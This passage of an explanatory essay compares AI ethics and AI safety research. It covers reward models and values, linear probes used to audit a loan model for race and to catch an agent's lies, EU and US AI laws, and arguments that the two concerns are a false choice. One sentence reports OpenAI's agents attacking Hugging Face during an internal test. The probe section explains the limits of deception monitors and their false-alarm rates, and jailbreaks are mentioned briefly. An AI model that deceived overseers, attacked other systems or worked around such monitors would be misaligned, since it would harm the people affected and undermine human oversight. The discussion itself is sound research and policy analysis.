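The two fields overlap most directly on human values. About 31% of the bridging papers address moral reasoning and 25% address reward models, compared with roughly 10% of the disengaged papers for each topic. A typical bridging paper starts from a safety technique, such as training a reward model on human feedback, and discusses whose feedback to use. Some of the confrontational papers argue against this approach because it may be impossible to combine people's conflicting values into a single target. Condorcet's voting problem gives this objection some support, since a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even when each voter's ranking is consistent.

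Both fields study adversarial robustness, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), but they do so separately. None of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational papers were about robustness, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers.

Roytburg and Miller suggest that safety researchers use participatory design to work out which human values a system should follow. Training a reward model can't settle that question if its developers choose whom to ask. Safety researchers' tools for looking inside models could in turn help people audit algorithms for bias.

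Sometimes a safeguard against one harm makes another worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Weidinger and colleagues, who noted that some ways of making language models less toxic had biased them against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof by Ghazi and colleagues that training a model to be both robust and private is harder than training it to be either alone. Researchers who check for only one kind of harm could miss these side effects.

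### One method applied to a loan score and to an agent

Researchers can use a probe to look for information inside a neural network. As the network processes an input, it produces intermediate lists of numbers. A probe takes one of these lists, *h*, multiplies each number by the matching weight in its own list, *w*, and adds up the results to get *w*·*h*. It then adds a constant and converts the total into a probability with the same formula that Austria's employment office used to score jobseekers.

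Suppose a lender has removed race from the data its network uses to score loan applicants. An auditor trains a probe to predict race from *h*, using test applicants whose race is known. If the probe does much better than chance, the network has inferred race from other data, such as addresses.

The network might contain this information without using it. To check, the auditor can remove the part of *h* that the probe relies on and let the network finish its calculation:

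*h*′ = *h* − ((*w*·*h*)/(*w*·*w*)) × *w*

For example, if *w* is (3, 4) and *h* is (5, 0), then *h*′ is (3.2, −2.4). The weighted total is now zero, as it would be for any other applicant, so this probe can no longer tell them apart. If the gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants shrinks, the information was probably contributing to it. (The network may have stored the same information in another form, so an unchanged gap would not prove that race played no part.)

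A safety researcher could use a probe in the same way to detect when an agent says something it internally represents as false. The mathematics is identical, but reliable examples are much harder to find. The auditor knew each applicant's race, whereas nobody has a large collection of cases in which an advanced agent was known to be trying to deceive people.

Researchers can instead train the probe on simple true and false sentences, but Levinstein and Herrmann, whom Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also quote, warn that such probes might detect negation rather than truth. A probe trained on "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" could get both right by detecting the word "not". It would then mark "Paris is not in Spain" as false.

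The safety researcher also needs a far more accurate probe. The auditor only wants to compare averages over thousands of applicants, so a few errors hardly matter. Suppose an agent makes a million statements, 100 of which are dangerous lies, and a probe catches 95% of the lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest statements. It raises

95 + 9,999 = 10,094

alarms, and fewer than 1% of them are real. This could still be useful if someone has time to investigate them all. But an interpretability method that works well on a loan score may give far less protection against an agent.

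### Laws on decision systems and on powerful models

The European Union dealt with both concerns in one law, the AI Act of 2024. The European Commission's 2021 draft was mainly about how people use AI. Legislators then added rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and kept the rules on decision systems.

Under the rules on decision systems, companies that supply "high-risk" AI for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or public benefits must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce large-scale risks to society, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

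American states have mostly passed separate laws. As of late 2026, the main rules on the two sides compare like this:

| | Decision systems | The most powerful models |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules depend on | Mostly what people use the system for | Mostly how much computing power went into training the model |
| European Union | Duties for high-risk uses, postponed from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Duties since August 2025, which the Commission has had the power to enforce since August 2026 |
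| California | From January 2027, businesses must tell people about automated decisions on matters such as jobs and loans, explain them on request and sometimes let people opt out | Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish safety plans and report critical incidents |
| Another state | Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then postponed it | New York's law on frontier developers applies from January 2027 |

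In both the European Union and California, the rules on powerful models came into effect before those on decision algorithms. The delays had more ordinary causes than the distraction claim suggests, although the order appears to support it. The European Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and proposed the postponement as part of a package to reduce burdens on business. In Colorado, companies objected to the cost and difficulty of complying. Governor Newsom gave a similar reason when he vetoed California's first bill on catastrophic risks in 2024. People who want either kind of law often face the same opposition from industry.

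Europeans still have some protection during the delay. Data protection authorities in Austria and the Netherlands took action against automated scoring long before the AI Act. When the Act's high-risk duties begin, they may not apply to some of the best-known cases, because its definition of AI could leave out both Austria's logistic regression and Robodebt's hand-written averaging rule. A law about AI is therefore too narrow to cover all harmful decision algorithms.

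Laws on decision algorithms and laws on catastrophic risk can both apply when a company uses a powerful general-purpose model to screen job applicants. They also share some tools, including risk assessments, record-keeping and incident reports. But someone who loses a job because of a faulty score mainly needs recourse. Laws on catastrophic risk don't offer this because they have to prevent the harm rather than correct it for one person at a time.

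### Whether the choice is a false one

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Lawfare), law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue that governments don't need to choose between the two concerns. They think each concern strengthens the case for regulating AI at every stage, from design to changes after release. Rules on present harms would give lawmakers something to amend when new dangers appeared, and fear of catastrophe could win support for regulation from people who had never worried about discrimination or privacy.

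The history of the AI Act supports much of this. Legislators added rules for powerful models to a law that already covered decision systems, and the later delay had other causes. Tokson and colleagues are right that one procedure can serve both purposes. Testers who try to provoke a model into producing abusive output can also learn how easily people can manipulate it and what dangerous information it contains.

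Some of their examples work less well. They suggest the government could screen models before companies deploy them. Screening might catch a biased hiring tool, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when nobody had deployed them. A law meant to prevent such an attack would have to cover what developers do inside their companies.

They also count it as a benefit that laws on present harms might discourage open-source AI, which is hard to regulate. Many people who worry about corporate power would call this a drawback. If anyone can download a model, its developer can't stop people from misusing it, but a few companies also can't decide who gets to use it or how much to charge. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers connecting the two fields disagree about how much central control is justified. Governments do have to choose on this question, or at least compromise.

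In *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, Ashby extends the argument to international politics. She rejects the idea that limited resources force governments to deal with only one kind of risk, and wants the United Nations and the Non-Aligned Movement to address both. She points out that wealthy countries have dominated the international meetings on AI, so people elsewhere have had little influence on which risks get attention.

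Ashby and Tokson et al. make a good case against ignoring either risk, but they don't explain how to divide a budget between the two. A regulator can write one law for both, but if it has money for ten more inspectors, it still has to decide how many will test powerful models and how many will check whether a benefits office is sending people false debts.
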